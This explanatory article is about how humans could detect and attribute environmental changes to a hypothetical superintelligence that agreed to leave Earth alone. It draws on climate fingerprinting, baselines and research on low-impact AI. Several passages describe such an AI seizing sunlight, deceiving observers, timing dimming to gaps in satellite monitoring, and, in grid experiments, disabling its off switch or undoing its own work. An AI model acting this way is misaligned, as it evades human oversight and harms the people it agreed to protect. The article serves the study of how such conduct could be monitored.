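# How to tell whether a superintelligence has changed the environment of a region it agreed to leave alone

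## The agreement, the protected region and how harm can cross its border

In environmental science, attribution means finding out what caused an observed change in the air, climate or light of a place, and how much each cause contributed. Climate scientists use it to separate the human influence on temperature from the effects of volcanoes and the Sun. Suppose humans one day share the solar system with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task, and the two sides agree to leave one region undisturbed. If the environment of that region then changes, the same methods could help determine whether the AI was responsible.

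The protected region in this imagined agreement is the Earth and the sunlight that reaches it. Outside the region, the AI may do as it likes, including mining planets, collecting solar power and running its computers, but it keeps its machines out of the region itself. This border is easy to define, but keeping machines out doesn't prevent all damage inside. A country can pollute a river that flows into its neighbor without sending a soldier across the border, and light, heat and fine dust cross the edge of a planet more freely than water crosses a national border. Cross-border harm is damage inside the region caused by activity outside it.

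Neither a superintelligence nor an agreement of this kind exists. People discuss the case because they disagree about whether humans could live alongside an AI with different goals, and a common hope is that space is large enough for both.

### The dispute over the Earth's sunlight

The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written for many years on the dangers of AI, rejects the hopeful argument that an AI with the rest of the solar system at its disposal would leave us this light because it would hardly miss it. He compares the AI to a man with 170 billion dollars, who would lose the same fraction of his fortune by giving a stranger 77 dollars. The stranger should not count on the money, because the man would still need a reason to give it. An AI would likewise need a reason to leave the Earth its sunlight, and one indifferent to humans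 has none.

On Yudkowsky's view, humans could keep the Earth's sunlight through trade only if they made something from it that the AI valued more than whatever the AI could make from the same light. The law of comparative advantage shows that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. But he argues that it does not show that the stronger party gains more by trading with the weaker one than by taking its land. Horses could still pull carts after the motor car arrived, but their work was no longer always worth the cost of their hay.

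All this assumes an AI that has no concern for humans and always wants more energy. A system satisfied with a few gigawatts would have no use for the last small fraction of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky defends the assumption of unlimited demand by arguing that companies reward their systems for persisting on hard problems, and that a company whose AI settled in the woods with one solar panel would consider it a failure and build another. He adds that an AI with a hundred goals would always want more energy if more energy always helped with just one of them. The commercial pressure is real, but the claim that it would lead to an AI that wants all the available energy is a conjecture about systems that nobody has built.

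Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, reaches a more hopeful result without assuming the AI is kind. In his basic model, the AI moves first and either trades for something humans own or steals it. The humans then punish the theft or let it pass. The AI gains most from unpunished theft and least from punished theft, with trade in between, so an AI that expects punishment will trade. It should expect punishment only where punishing would hurt the humans less than the loss. Thompson then removes punishment from the model and looks for other restraints. If humans can move to a rival AI, one that takes too much loses its supply. If no rival exists but the AI plans far ahead, it gains more by taking a share every year than by ruining the people who produce it. An AI with no lasting stake in human output may still pay in advance for goods that do not exist yet, because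 nobody can steal them and humans could refuse to produce more than they need to live. The worst outcome requires an AI that is beyond punishment, faces no rival and is short-sighted.

These restraints assume that the AI wants something humans make, and humans do not make sunlight. Thompson's AI would keep the Earth lit to get what humans produce, but Yudkowsky doubts that their output would be worth the sunlight to the AI.

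Thompson's basic model also assumes that humans see every theft. If they can miss some, deterrence depends on how often they catch one. Let S be the AI's gain from a theft that escapes notice, E its gain from honest trade, P the size of its loss under punishment, and p the probability that humans detect and punish a theft. In a simple extension of the model, which is an illustration and not Thompson's own, the AI gains more on average from trade than from theft when p is greater than (S − E)/(S + P). If S is 10, E is 6 and P is 10 (all invented values), humans must detect and punish more than one theft in five. If P is only 2, they must detect and punish more than one in three. There is also serious doubt about whether humans could enforce any finding against a superintelligence.

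A bargain could rely on the AI's character rather than its interests. People would look for an AI that keeps its promises even when it could safely break them, set it free to grow, and ask it in return to leave a share of the universe to humans. The bargain would then depend on choosing an honest AI, and the promise itself wouldn't help people choose, because a dishonest AI would make the same one.

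*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on an internet forum, relies on a weaker assumption, that a superintelligence would have a faint goodwill towards humans. It argues that preserving humanity would take so little of a superintelligence's resources that slight concern would be enough, and that training on human writing might plausibly leave it with that much. Humans would probably not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out either, if saving it were cheap and safe. In the discussion under the essay, one commenter brings up Yudkowsky's billionaire and humanity's own record with indigenous peoples and extinct species. Another answers that people do spend something on endangered species, and that a similar fraction of an AI's resources would be enough to preserve humanity. But the essay is about survival, which requires much less than leaving Earth undisturbed. A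 reply in the same discussion grants that an AI willing to use very few resources might let the living die and restart humanity later from genetic data, so an AI could have this kind of goodwill and still break the agreement completely.

If the AI is as indifferent to humans and as eager for resources as Yudkowsky expects, there will be no agreement to monitor. Measurement is useful when the AI neither ruins the Earth nor fully honours the agreement. Thompson's patient autocrat is one such case, because it has good reason to keep the Earth going and equally good reason to take one per cent.

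### Physical routes into the region

The most direct way for harm to cross the border is shade. *Welfare Biology and AI* (Drescher, 2026) works through the effects of a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors in orbit around the Sun, placed at Mercury's distance. The share of sunlight that the Earth loses roughly equals the share of the surrounding sphere that the collectors cover, so complete cover would cut direct sunlight to about zero. On the schedule that Drescher takes from Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, machines dismantle Mercury in 31 years. The swarm grows exponentially because each batch of collectors powers the making of the next. Sunlight on the Earth therefore hardly changes for 27 years and drops by a few per cent in the 28th, and most of the loss comes in the last two or three. Observers who waited for an obvious dimming would have very little time left. The AI could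 leave a gap for the Earth and lose very little collecting area, but collectors fail and drift, so the Earth would be shaded if the AI merely stopped maintaining the gap.

Even if the AI's solar collectors block none of the Earth's sunlight, they can still warm the Earth with infrared, the radiation that warm objects give off. Nearly all the energy they absorb must leave again as heat once the AI has used it. For example, a swarm that caught 1 per cent of the Sun's output, blocked none of the Earth's light and radiated evenly in all directions would add about 1 per cent to the power reaching the Earth, or some 14 watts of infrared on each square metre that faces the Sun. A complete shell with a gap to let sunlight reach the Earth would roughly double the incoming power. The AI could point its radiators elsewhere, but an agreement that mentioned only sunlight would not require it to.

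Machinery close to the Earth would warm it with waste heat. A computer orbiting at 500 kilometres and radiating evenly in all directions would send roughly a third of its heat towards the Earth. Drescher estimates that waste heat equal to 1 per cent of the sunlight falling on the Earth would warm the planet by about 0.7 degrees Celsius. That much heat is around ninety times the power humanity now uses, and about what the illustrative swarm would deliver from near Mercury. Averaged over the Earth's surface, it amounts to a forcing (an outside influence on the planet's energy balance) of about 3.3 watts per square metre. Drescher's estimate uses only the law that hotter bodies radiate more. It leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds, so the real warming would probably be larger.

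Matter can also enter the region as particles too fine to look like trespass. Human spacecraft already release such particles. When they fall out of orbit they burn up, and their metal vapour condenses into particles that sink into the stratosphere, where the ozone layer lies. For *Metals from spacecraft reentry in stratospheric aerosol particles*, Murphy, Abou-Ghanem and colleagues (2023) carried a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts atoms by weight, on research flights from Alaska in February and March 2023 and analysed more than 500,000 single particles. They estimate that 10 per cent (give or take 7 percentage points) of the stratosphere's sulphuric acid particles above about 120 nanometres in diameter contain metal from spacecraft. They reached this figure by estimating that about half of such particles contain iron from meteors, and that about a fifth of those contain more aluminium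 than meteors would supply.

The excess aluminium points to spacecraft rather than meteors because meteors also bring sodium, which spacecraft hardly contain, and sodium showed no matching excess. In over 200 particles, the ratio of niobium to hafnium, two rare metals, matched that of an alloy found in certain rocket nozzles. Spacecraft are also estimated to supply about 210 tonnes of aluminium vapour a year, against about 20 from meteoroids. Murphy and colleagues established a change and its cause, but not whether it does harm, since they identified no definite effect of the metals on climate or ozone.

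Satellite launches rose from fewer than 300 a year a decade earlier to more than 2,800 in 2025, according to Clubic's *Des chercheurs européens alertent vivement sur l'impact méconnu des satellites*. SatNews' *Orbital Data Center Constellations Face Scrutiny Over Atmospheric Re-entry Pollution* (2026) shows that concern about pollution from re-entry now extends to planned data centres in orbit. *Spacecraft, Ablation Processes, and Metals in the Stratosphere* (Murphy, Schill and Lawler, 2026) reports that in many cases measurements can be used to work out how much of a metal came from meteoroids and how much from spacecraft. Under the imagined agreement, it would be harder to tell the AI's spacecraft from human ones, since both might use the same alloys. The agreement could therefore require the AI to mix a tracer metal into everything it flies near the Earth. The 2023 team estimate that they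 could detect a suitable new metal even if less than 100 kilograms of it were released worldwide each year. A tracer would help identify accidental pollution, but it would not help if the AI set out to deceive.

### Detection, attribution and two ways to be wrong

A tenant suspects that her downstairs neighbour is overheating her flat. On winter nights her thermometer averages 20 degrees, but the temperature varies with the weather and her cooking. This is like natural variability, the changes a system shows without interference, whether from its own internal motion or from natural causes such as volcanoes and the Sun. A heater under her floor would be a forcing. If the thermometer reads 25 one night, she has a detection, because the reading is too high to be plausibly due to chance, but she does not yet know the cause. The next step is attribution, in which she compares what she finds with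 the fingerprint of each possible cause, the pattern that cause is expected to leave. A heater below should warm the floor before the ceiling and one room more than the others, while mild weather should also warm the stairwell.

She can make a false accusation against a blameless neighbour, or she can miss a violation by attributing the neighbour's heat to mild weather. With one thermometer and one night's reading, she can make either error rarer only by making the other more common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that temperatures on ordinary nights follow a bell curve with a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 1 degree, and that the neighbour's heater adds 1.5 degrees. If she complains whenever the reading reaches 22 degrees, she will be wrong on about 2 ordinary nights in 100 and will miss the heater on 69 per cent of the nights it runs. If she waits for 23, she will complain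 on about 1 ordinary night in 700 but miss the heater on 93 per cent of the nights it runs. The right threshold depends on how much harm each error would do. Between humans and a superintelligence, a false accusation could wreck an agreement that was protecting the Earth, while a missed violation could let a swarm of collectors keep doubling.

Atmospheric scientists recently went through both steps with a single rocket. *Measurement of a lithium plume from the uncontrolled re-entry* (Wing, Gerding and Plane, 2026) reports a tenfold rise in lithium 96 kilometres above northern Germany, about 20 hours after the upper stage of a Falcon 9 burned up in February 2025. The rise was clear because their lidar, a laser that makes lithium atoms glow, had found at most 3 atoms per cubic centimetre for more than five hours before it found 31 just after midnight.

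To test whether the lithium came from the rocket, Wing, Gerding and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of the same title, asked whether the air had come from the right place, whether the rocket carried enough lithium, and whether the lithium could have had a natural source. They traced 8,000 simulated paths backwards through winds from an atmospheric model, with random variations scaled to radar measurements, and the most likely origin lay across the rocket's track west of Ireland. The stage held about 30 kilograms of lithium, roughly a year's supply at the natural rate of 80 grams a day. Layers of charged metal atoms sometimes form at these heights and could release lithium, but nearby instruments recorded no strong layer in the hours before and no magnetic storm.

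That is persuasive, but the case was easy. The European Space Agency supplied the rocket's path, nobody tried to hide it, and meteors contain so little lithium that a small amount stands out. Nature Asia (2026) reports the team's caution that they studied only one piece of debris and that the method can't detect some of the material because it changes chemically on the way down.

### The order of work

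Nobody can test these methods on a superintelligence, so the evidence comes from similar problems in climate research, measurements of the Sun from space, the verification of arms treaties, and the law on pollution between states. All of these dealt with nature, industries or governments. They are a good guide to what instruments can detect when the party being monitored is careless or secretive in ordinary ways, but a less reliable guide when that party understands the instruments better than the people who made them.

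Observers need to record a baseline before any suspicion arises. The baseline is the state or course of events against which they will measure later change. Murphy and colleagues found spacecraft metals even in samples from 1998, the oldest in their comparison, so a baseline recorded then would already have included some pollution. Observers can then look for changes too large to be chance and compare each one with the patterns expected from nature, human activity and the AI. They also need to add up harms that are too small to detect or to matter individually, because a thousand of them may matter together. Only then can the parties decide whether the AI broke the agreement, and how sure they must be before saying so.

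## Choosing what to measure and what to compare it with

An agreement to leave the Earth undisturbed cannot forbid every change. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) point out in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that whatever an AI does, or declines to do, changes where particles end up, and that these differences grow with time. They want an AI that pursues its goal while changing little else, so they need a definition of a small change. People drafting an agreement would need one too, so they would have to choose which quantities matter and a baseline for each.

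### The protected quantities

Climate scientists' existing lists of variables are a starting point. The Global Climate Observing System, a UN-backed monitoring programme, has agreed on 55 Essential Climate Variables, according to ESA's *How Sentinel-3 tracks climate change*. Reflective's *Observational requirements for climate monitoring* gives a shorter list, which includes surface temperature, rainfall, ozone, sea ice, air quality, ultraviolet light at the ground and ocean circulation. Reflective is an organisation that has published a research plan on stratospheric aerosol injection, the proposal to cool the Earth by releasing reflective particles high in the atmosphere. Its problem is close to the one here, because researchers would have to separate the effects of a deliberate intervention from climate changes with other causes.

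To monitor the agreement, people should also measure quantities through which outside activity could affect the region, such as the sunlight and infrared arriving from space and the metals in the stratosphere. These change sooner than the climate does. Shade cuts the sunlight at once, but the oceans take years to cool, so observers who recorded only temperature would detect the change late.

With a short list, the AI would also know where it could do harm without breaking the agreement. Armstrong and Levinstein propose listing millions or even billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI could hardly gain great power without disturbing some of them. In their scheme, the AI estimates its own effect on these quantities, so nobody has to measure them. Humans checking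 an agreement would have to take the measurements, though, and a longer list would bring more false alarms. If observers tested 55 independent quantities, each with a 1 in 100 chance of a false alarm, they would have a 42 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

### Starting the record early

Observers can learn how much a quantity varies on its own only while nobody is disturbing it, so the record must begin before the AI's activity does. Reflective's *Southern Hemisphere in-situ monitoring* makes this argument about stratospheric aerosols, which are fine particles in the upper air. Scientists know their usual abundance well at some latitudes but poorly in the tropics and the south. If an experiment released particles there now, researchers might not be able to tell them from the background. Reflective therefore proposes to launch instrument balloons every three months from one tropical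 and one southern site for about three years. Each site would get twelve profiles, three for each season, which is enough to show the seasonal cycle. But three years may well pass without a large volcanic eruption, and observers who had never recorded one could mistake the next for interference.

How long observers need to measure depends on what Reflective calls the time of emergence, the time it takes for a change to stand out from the background. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region's yearly temperature varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.15 °C, and that the AI adds 0.01 °C a year. The measured trend would reach twice its standard error only after about 23 years, when the region had warmed by more than 0.2 °C. If the AI added 0.02 °C a year, observers would need about 14 years. Both figures treat each year as independent of the last, but warm years tend to follow warm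 years, so the real wait would be longer.

### A fixed state, a permitted range or a world without the AI

Suppose human emissions warm a region by 0.2 °C a decade, and 20 years into the agreement observers find it 0.5 °C warmer. If the baseline is a fixed past state, such as the temperature when the agreement began, the AI is held responsible for the whole 0.5 °C. If the baseline is what would have happened without the AI, humans account for 0.4 °C and the AI for 0.1 °C. This no-AI baseline is fairer, but it relies on a model. If the model's estimate of human warming could be off by 0.1 °C either way, the AI's share could be anything from zero to 0.2 °C. A third option is to permit any temperature within 0.6 °C of the starting one, which needs no model, and the AI would have complied.

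The table compares this case with three others. All the numbers are invented, in degrees Celsius, and leave out natural variability.

| What happened in 20 years | Observed change | Charged to the AI: fixed baseline | Charged to the AI: permitted range | Charged to the AI: no-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans +0.4, AI +0.1 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Humans +0.7, AI 0 | +0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
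| Humans 0, AI +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Humans +0.4, AI −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |

If observers compare the region with a fixed past state, they will blame the AI for warming that humans caused. They will also overlook any shade from the AI that happens to cancel that warming, even though crops would get less light. The choice of past state matters too. Terra Daily's *Scientists warn of record heat, threats to climate monitoring* reports that an annual study by more than 70 scientists put global temperatures in 2025 at about 1.39 °C above preindustrial levels, with human activity responsible for 1.37 °C. Under a preindustrial baseline, an AI that began work that year would have been in breach by about 1.39 °C from the start.

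A permitted range is easy to check, but it has to be wide enough for natural variability and human emissions, so the AI can add its own changes as long as the total stays within the range. The no-AI baseline is the only one of the three that separates the AI's contribution from everyone else's, so it should be used to decide blame. A permitted range could still serve as an alarm that works even when the parties disagree about the model.

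The no-AI baseline is also hard to estimate. A superintelligence nearby would change how humans live, so nobody could say what their emissions would have been without it. The simplest remedy is to put actual human emissions into the model, but then the AI could pay people to burn coal and the model would attribute the warming to humans. An agreement would need a separate rule against that.

Weather is also chaotic, so any machine the AI runs may eventually affect where a particular storm forms. Armstrong and Levinstein discuss an AI that changes who wins a very close election by serving a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits that morning. They would not count this as a large impact, because countless other small events could have done the same. They look for changes that someone could have predicted. For the agreement, this means comparing climates rather than individual storms.

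Some events, however, belong in the baseline exactly as they happened. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who has a 10 per cent chance of walking into a room and knocking over a vase. A baseline that averages over both outcomes is wrong whether or not the person comes. The right comparison is with what would have happened on that occasion, but the paper leaves open how anyone could establish this outside a simulation. Climate scientists can partly do so by adding a volcanic eruption to their model after it happens, but they cannot reproduce every slow movement of the ocean.

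### Lessons from research on low-impact AI

The choice of baseline also affects the AI's incentives. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, using simulated agents moving on small grids. An agent's score is its task reward minus β × d(s, s′), where s is the current state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

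In one of these worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer while the agent crosses the room. If the baseline is the starting state, the customer's meal counts against the agent. With this baseline, agents learned to take the sushi off the belt under two of the three ways of measuring d. An AI that had to keep the Earth as it was on the day of signing would have a similar reason to stop humans from burning coal or clearing forests, and could comply best by controlling the people the agreement was meant to protect.

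A baseline in which the agent does nothing removed this incentive but gave the agent a reason to undo its own work. In this test, agents earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken without them, so the intact vase counted as a deviation, and many of the agents put it back on the belt after collecting the reward. Similarly, if humans asked the AI to deflect an asteroid, a strict no-AI baseline would count every city it saved as a disturbance. The agreement should therefore exempt help that humans request.

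The team's solution was to reset the baseline at every step and ask what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. This performed well in all their tests of side effects when they combined it with a suitable measure of d. But in the 2020 paper, four of the same five researchers recommended against it. They describe an agent that opens a door on its way to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. The agent can be penalized for this when it opens the door, but once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so a baseline reset at that point gives the agent no reason to turn back and close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore run their baseline from the beginning of the task and rely on the task reward to discourage agents from undoing their own good work.

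The 2020 advice is safer for a long agreement. If inspectors asked each January what the coming year would be like without any further action by the AI, they would treat a swarm of solar collectors it had built the year before as part of the baseline. The estimate of what would have happened without the AI should always start from the date of the agreement.

The grid experiments also bear on how to count a change. One measure in the 2018 paper gave the maximum penalty for any irreversible step, so breaking a hundred vases drew the same penalty as breaking one, and agents that used it took the destructive short cut in a test designed to expose this. An agreement that records only whether a breach occurred would have the same fault. Krakovna and colleagues also compared penalties for losses alone with penalties for any change. In a world where the agent could disable its own off switch, some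 agents penalised only for losses disabled it, while their counterparts penalised for any change did not. This is a reason to protect the Earth against unrequested improvements as well as damage.

These were very simple worlds, and in the 2018 experiments the researchers had a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing, which nobody has for the Earth. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, reviewed the field and found that low impact was still hard to define formally. The examples are useful mainly as warnings about how a baseline can go wrong.

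### How an updated baseline hides slow change

Routine updating also shifts baselines. Suppose a region warms by 0.01 °C a year, and each year observers compare its temperature with the mean of the preceding 30 years. The midpoint of those 30 years is 15.5 years back, so the region is 15.5 × 0.01 = 0.155 °C above its baseline. That difference stays the same every year, even after 300 years, when the region has warmed by 3 °C.

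Weather services update their averages in much the same way. A climate normal is a 30-year average, a length that became standard mainly because only 30 years of data were available when it was recommended. *Guidelines on the Calculation of Climate Normals* (WMO, 2017), from the UN's weather agency, explains that normals are used to predict the conditions people are likely to meet, which calls for recent data, and as a benchmark for long-term change, which calls for a fixed period. One period can't serve both uses in a warming climate, so WMO moves its standard normals forward every ten years and keeps 1961–1990 as a fixed reference. If the region in the example used only the standard normals, its excess would climb from 0.155 to 0.245 °C over a decade and drop back at the next update.

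People's sense of what is normal also changes over time, which the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly named "shifting baselines" in 1995. As he recalls in The Solutions Journal, each generation judges later change against the world it first sees and commonly ignores the standards of earlier generations. A biologist who starts work among depleted fish stocks will notice only what disappears afterwards. An agreement with a superintelligence might have to last for centuries, and a patient AI could take its share slowly. Eventually, none of the humans checking would remember the sky as it was when their predecessors signed, so they would need the original measurements and a rule against replacing them.

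### Comparing a disturbed site with an undisturbed one

Ecologists often compare a disturbed site with a similar undisturbed one, called the control, so that they don't have to model what would have happened without the disturbance. In a before-after-control-impact design, they measure both sites before and after the event. Suppose a power station starts releasing warm water into a river. The water downstream warms from 15 to 17 °C, while the water upstream, which the discharge cannot reach, warms from 14 to 15 °C. The weather presumably warmed both stretches by 1 °C, which would mean the power station added the other 1 °C downstream. Because the calculation compares changes in temperature, the permanent difference between the two sites doesn't affect the result.

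Economists call this subtraction difference-in-differences, and they have studied what happens when the disturbance reaches the control. *Bayesian shrinkage priors for penalized synthetic control estimators* (2025) describes how Philadelphia's tax on sweetened drinks cut purchases in the city, while sales rose in neighbouring areas, probably because people shopped across the border. Researchers who used those areas as the control would overstate the effect of the tax. If a disturbance pushes both places in the same direction, the effect looks too small.

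The usual way to avoid spillovers into a control is to choose one further away. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a study of large government-financed factories in which Garin and Rothbaum chose control counties that had similar populations, lay outside the main manufacturing centres and did not border a county with a factory. If the protected region is the Earth, there may be nowhere far enough away. A swarm that dims the Sun would dim it over both the disturbed site and the control. If both cool by 0.5 °C, subtracting one change from the other gives zero, and the better the two sites match, the more completely the comparison hides the harm. Other planets make poor controls because their climates are very different and the AI may be working on them.

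Some comparison is still possible if the harm is uneven. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) includes a case in which the disturbance reaches every control. The method assumes that the effect on each place is b × exp(−d), where d is the place's distance from the source, and estimates b from the differences between places. This might suit waste heat concentrated in one part of the Earth. But the estimate depends on the assumed pattern, and if every place received the same dose, there would be no differences to use.

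### What a gap in the record costs

Observers have no undisturbed Earth for comparison, so they depend heavily on records of the Earth's own past, and every break in those records weakens the comparison. Suppose a satellite instrument fails and its replacement begins operating a year later, with readings 0.3 per cent lower. If each instrument could be wrong by 0.2 per cent, nobody can tell whether the quantity fell during the gap or the difference comes from the instruments. If the two had operated at the same time, even briefly, observers could have measured the difference between their readings and corrected for it.

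For detecting change, consistency can matter more than the quality of the site. WMO gives the example of a thermometer at a lighthouse on a cliff top. The site breaks the rules for good placement, but if nothing important about it has changed in 100 years, its record is still likely to be a reliable guide to change. Moving the thermometer even a short distance to a better site could spoil that record.

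Several environmental records are now at risk. NASA set 1 December 2026 as the end of science observations by its Terra satellite, after nearly 27 years (Kothari, 2026, *NASA's Terra satellite to end science observations December 1*). *The Imminent Data Desert* (Salawitch, Smith and colleagues, 2025) warns of a coming loss of measurements in the stratosphere, where instruments on two ageing satellites have helped scientists understand human damage to the ozone layer. Scientists also warn that the world could lose sight of how severe climate change is if agencies stop monitoring the whole planet's energy balance, which an AI's waste heat would disturb (Live Science, *Earth's energy imbalance is off the charts*).

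The satellite record of sea level is a good example of how to switch from one instrument to the next. Satellites have measured sea level along the same track since the early 1990s. The latest, Sentinel-6B, was launched in November 2025 and has been flying 30 seconds behind its predecessor, so that both measure almost the same water. It is due to become the reference for other sea-level missions in January 2027, according to NASA JPL's *NASA, European Sea Level Satellite Prepped for New Role*.

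When no replacement is ready, cheaper instruments can cover part of the gap. Reflective's *Securing continuity in climate monitoring* argues that even a few months without measurements can make it harder to separate natural variability from the effects of an intervention. It proposes reviewing every few years which instruments will stop before their replacements start, and filling the gaps with research flights and extra balloons. Humans monitoring the agreement would need to have these ready before a gap begins, because the AI could read the same retirement schedules and dim the sunlight while nobody was measuring.

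## Matching a change to its cause with climate fingerprints

Suppose the instruments have kept running and have recorded a cooling of the Earth's surface. Shade from solar collectors, dust from a volcano and a fall in greenhouse gases would all lower the global average temperature, so the average alone is not enough to identify the cause. But each would produce a different pattern of change in the atmosphere, called a fingerprint, and climate scientists most often tell them apart with a method called optimal fingerprinting.

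The German climate scientist Klaus Hasselmann laid the groundwork for climate fingerprinting in 1979. He argued that researchers should test a whole pattern of change at once instead of testing each place separately, since natural variability can hide a change at any one place. Sippel (2022) quotes this argument in *Trend Attribution 2*, a summer-school lecture, and reports results from simulations with one climate model. The global mean temperature stood out from natural variability three times as clearly as the temperature at any single place, and the most favourable pattern stood out about ten times as clearly.

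### Fitting fingerprints to the observations

To obtain a fingerprint, researchers run a climate model several times with one forcing switched on, such as rising carbon dioxide, and the others switched off. They average the runs so that most of the random weather cancels out. They then look for the combination of fingerprints that best reproduces the observed changes:

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + ε

Here y is the list of observed changes, with one entry for each place, height or period. Each x is the fingerprint of one cause, the β in front of it is that cause's scaling factor, and ε is natural variability. A scaling factor of 0.5 means the cause had half the effect the model predicted.

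Researchers cannot observe ε separately, so they need a rule for estimating the factors. The classic rule is generalised least squares:

β̂ = (XᵀC⁻¹X)⁻¹XᵀC⁻¹y

The columns of X are the fingerprints, ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of a matrix, and ⁻¹ marks an inverse. C is the covariance matrix of natural variability, which records how widely each entry of y varies and how closely each pair of entries varies together. Because the formula uses the inverse of C, entries that naturally vary widely get little weight.

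Suppose a cause should warm two places by 1 °C each, and observers measure 0.8 °C in one and 0.2 °C in the other. A plain average gives a scaling factor of 0.5. But suppose the temperature naturally varies independently in the two places, with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C in the first and 0.3 °C in the second. The first measurement then gets nine times the weight of the second, and the factor is 0.74.

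Neighbouring places rarely vary independently, and C accounts for this too. If two places vary equally and their correlation is 0.8, the pattern in which both warm has nine times the variance of the pattern in which one warms while the other cools. Shared warming often occurs naturally, so it is weak evidence of an outside cause. The formula gives more weight to the pattern of one place warming while the other cools, because it is much rarer. Statisticians call the shared warming a noisy direction, and the same reasoning applies to patterns that span hundreds of places.

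Each scaling factor has an uncertainty interval. If the interval excludes 0, researchers say they have detected the cause's effect. If it also includes 1, the effect is consistent with the predicted size, and *Regularized Fingerprinting with Linearly Optimal Weight Matrix in Detection and Attribution* (Li and Li, 2025) describes this as enough evidence to attribute the change to that cause. Hasselmann was more cautious, writing in a 1997 passage quoted by Sippel that attribution can only ever be a test of consistency, because some overlooked cause might have produced the same change. A wide interval can also pass both tests without establishing the effect's size. If it runs from 0.1 to 3, the true effect could be a tenth of the prediction or three times as large.

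### Estimating natural variability

Nobody has centuries of precise measurements of an undisturbed Earth, so researchers estimate C from control runs, which are simulations of the preindustrial climate with outside influences held constant. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved optimal fingerprinting based on estimating equations reaffirms anthropogenic effect*, cut 29 long simulations into 181 stretches of 70 years each. Their global analysis used 696 observed values, and a covariance matrix for that many values contains 242,556 separate numbers. With only 181 stretches, the raw estimate of the matrix has no inverse, which the formula requires.

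Researchers used to handle this by keeping only the largest patterns of variability, but the results depended heavily on how many they kept. More recent work replaces the raw estimate S with S + λI, where I is a matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and λ is a positive number. This adds a little independent noise to every entry and makes the matrix invertible. But the scaling factors no longer have the smallest possible error, so Li, Wang and their colleagues call the word "optimal" a misnomer. The usual intervals are also too narrow, because they don't fully allow for the uncertainty in C. Li and Li propose choosing λ to minimise the error in the scaling factors, and calculating intervals that include this uncertainty.

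The fingerprints are also uncertain, because an average of a few dozen model runs still contains some random weather. If researchers treat the fingerprints as exact, the scaling factors will be biased. Total least squares, a variant of the method, corrects for this by dividing the squared misfit between model and observations by 1 + β₁²/n₁ + β₂²/n₂ + …, where β₁ is the first fingerprint's scaling factor and n₁ is the number of runs averaged to produce that fingerprint. The correction matters less as researchers average more runs.

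### An example with shade and reflecting particles

Observers might suspect either shade from solar collectors or particles released high in the atmosphere. Particles would cool the surface by reflecting sunlight back to space, but they would also absorb heat and warm the stratosphere. Shade would cool both the surface and the stratosphere. The numbers below are invented and could be in degrees Celsius.

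| | Surface | Stratosphere |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of a standard amount of shade | −1 | −0.3 |
| Fingerprint of a standard amount of particles | −1 | +1 |
| Observed change | −0.5 | −0.2 |

*Possible impacts of a future grand solar minimum on climate* supports the minus signs for shade in the table. It simulated a Sun with about 0.12 per cent less total power and found cooling of roughly 0.1 °C at the surface and at most about 1.2 °C at the top of the stratosphere. The proportions differ from those in the table partly because the simulated Sun lost a larger share of its ultraviolet light, which heats the stratosphere, than of its other light. Collectors that blocked all colours equally would not cause this uneven loss.

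Let a be the scaling factor for shade and b the one for particles. The surface measurement gives −a − b = −0.5, and the stratospheric measurement gives −0.3a + b = −0.2. Adding the equations gives −1.3a = −0.7, so a is 0.54 and b is −0.04. If each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of a is 0.1 × √2 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.11. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, which gives 0.54 ± 0.21 for shade. The same calculation gives −0.04 ± 0.16 for particles.

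The interval for shade, 0.33 to 0.75, excludes 0, so the observers have detected an effect with the pattern of shade. The interval for particles includes 0, so they have no evidence of particles, though they can't rule out a release of up to about 0.12 of the standard amount.

The interval for shade also excludes 1, but that means little here because the standard amount in the table is just a unit of measurement. The test against 1 requires a predicted size, and nobody has one for an activity that the AI has not declared. Climate scientists can predict the effect of carbon dioxide because they know roughly how much people have released. Observers of an AI could make a similar prediction only if the AI declared its collectors or if telescopes found enough of them to calculate the shade. A factor of 0.54 would then suggest that the collectors cast about half the expected shade or that the climate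 model overestimated the shade's effect.

Leaving a cause off the list can lead to a false accusation. Suppose the observers had never thought of shade and fitted only the fingerprint for particles. The best factor would be 0.15 ± 0.14, which just excludes 0, so they would report a release of particles that never happened. They could catch the mistake by checking how far the measurements are from the fit. Both would be 0.35 below it, and random errors of 0.1 would produce a combined misfit that large less than once in a million times. Allen and Tett (1999) introduced a residual consistency test based on this idea in *Checking for model consistency in optimal fingerprinting*. A fit with shade alone passes easily, with a factor of 0.51 ± 0.19.

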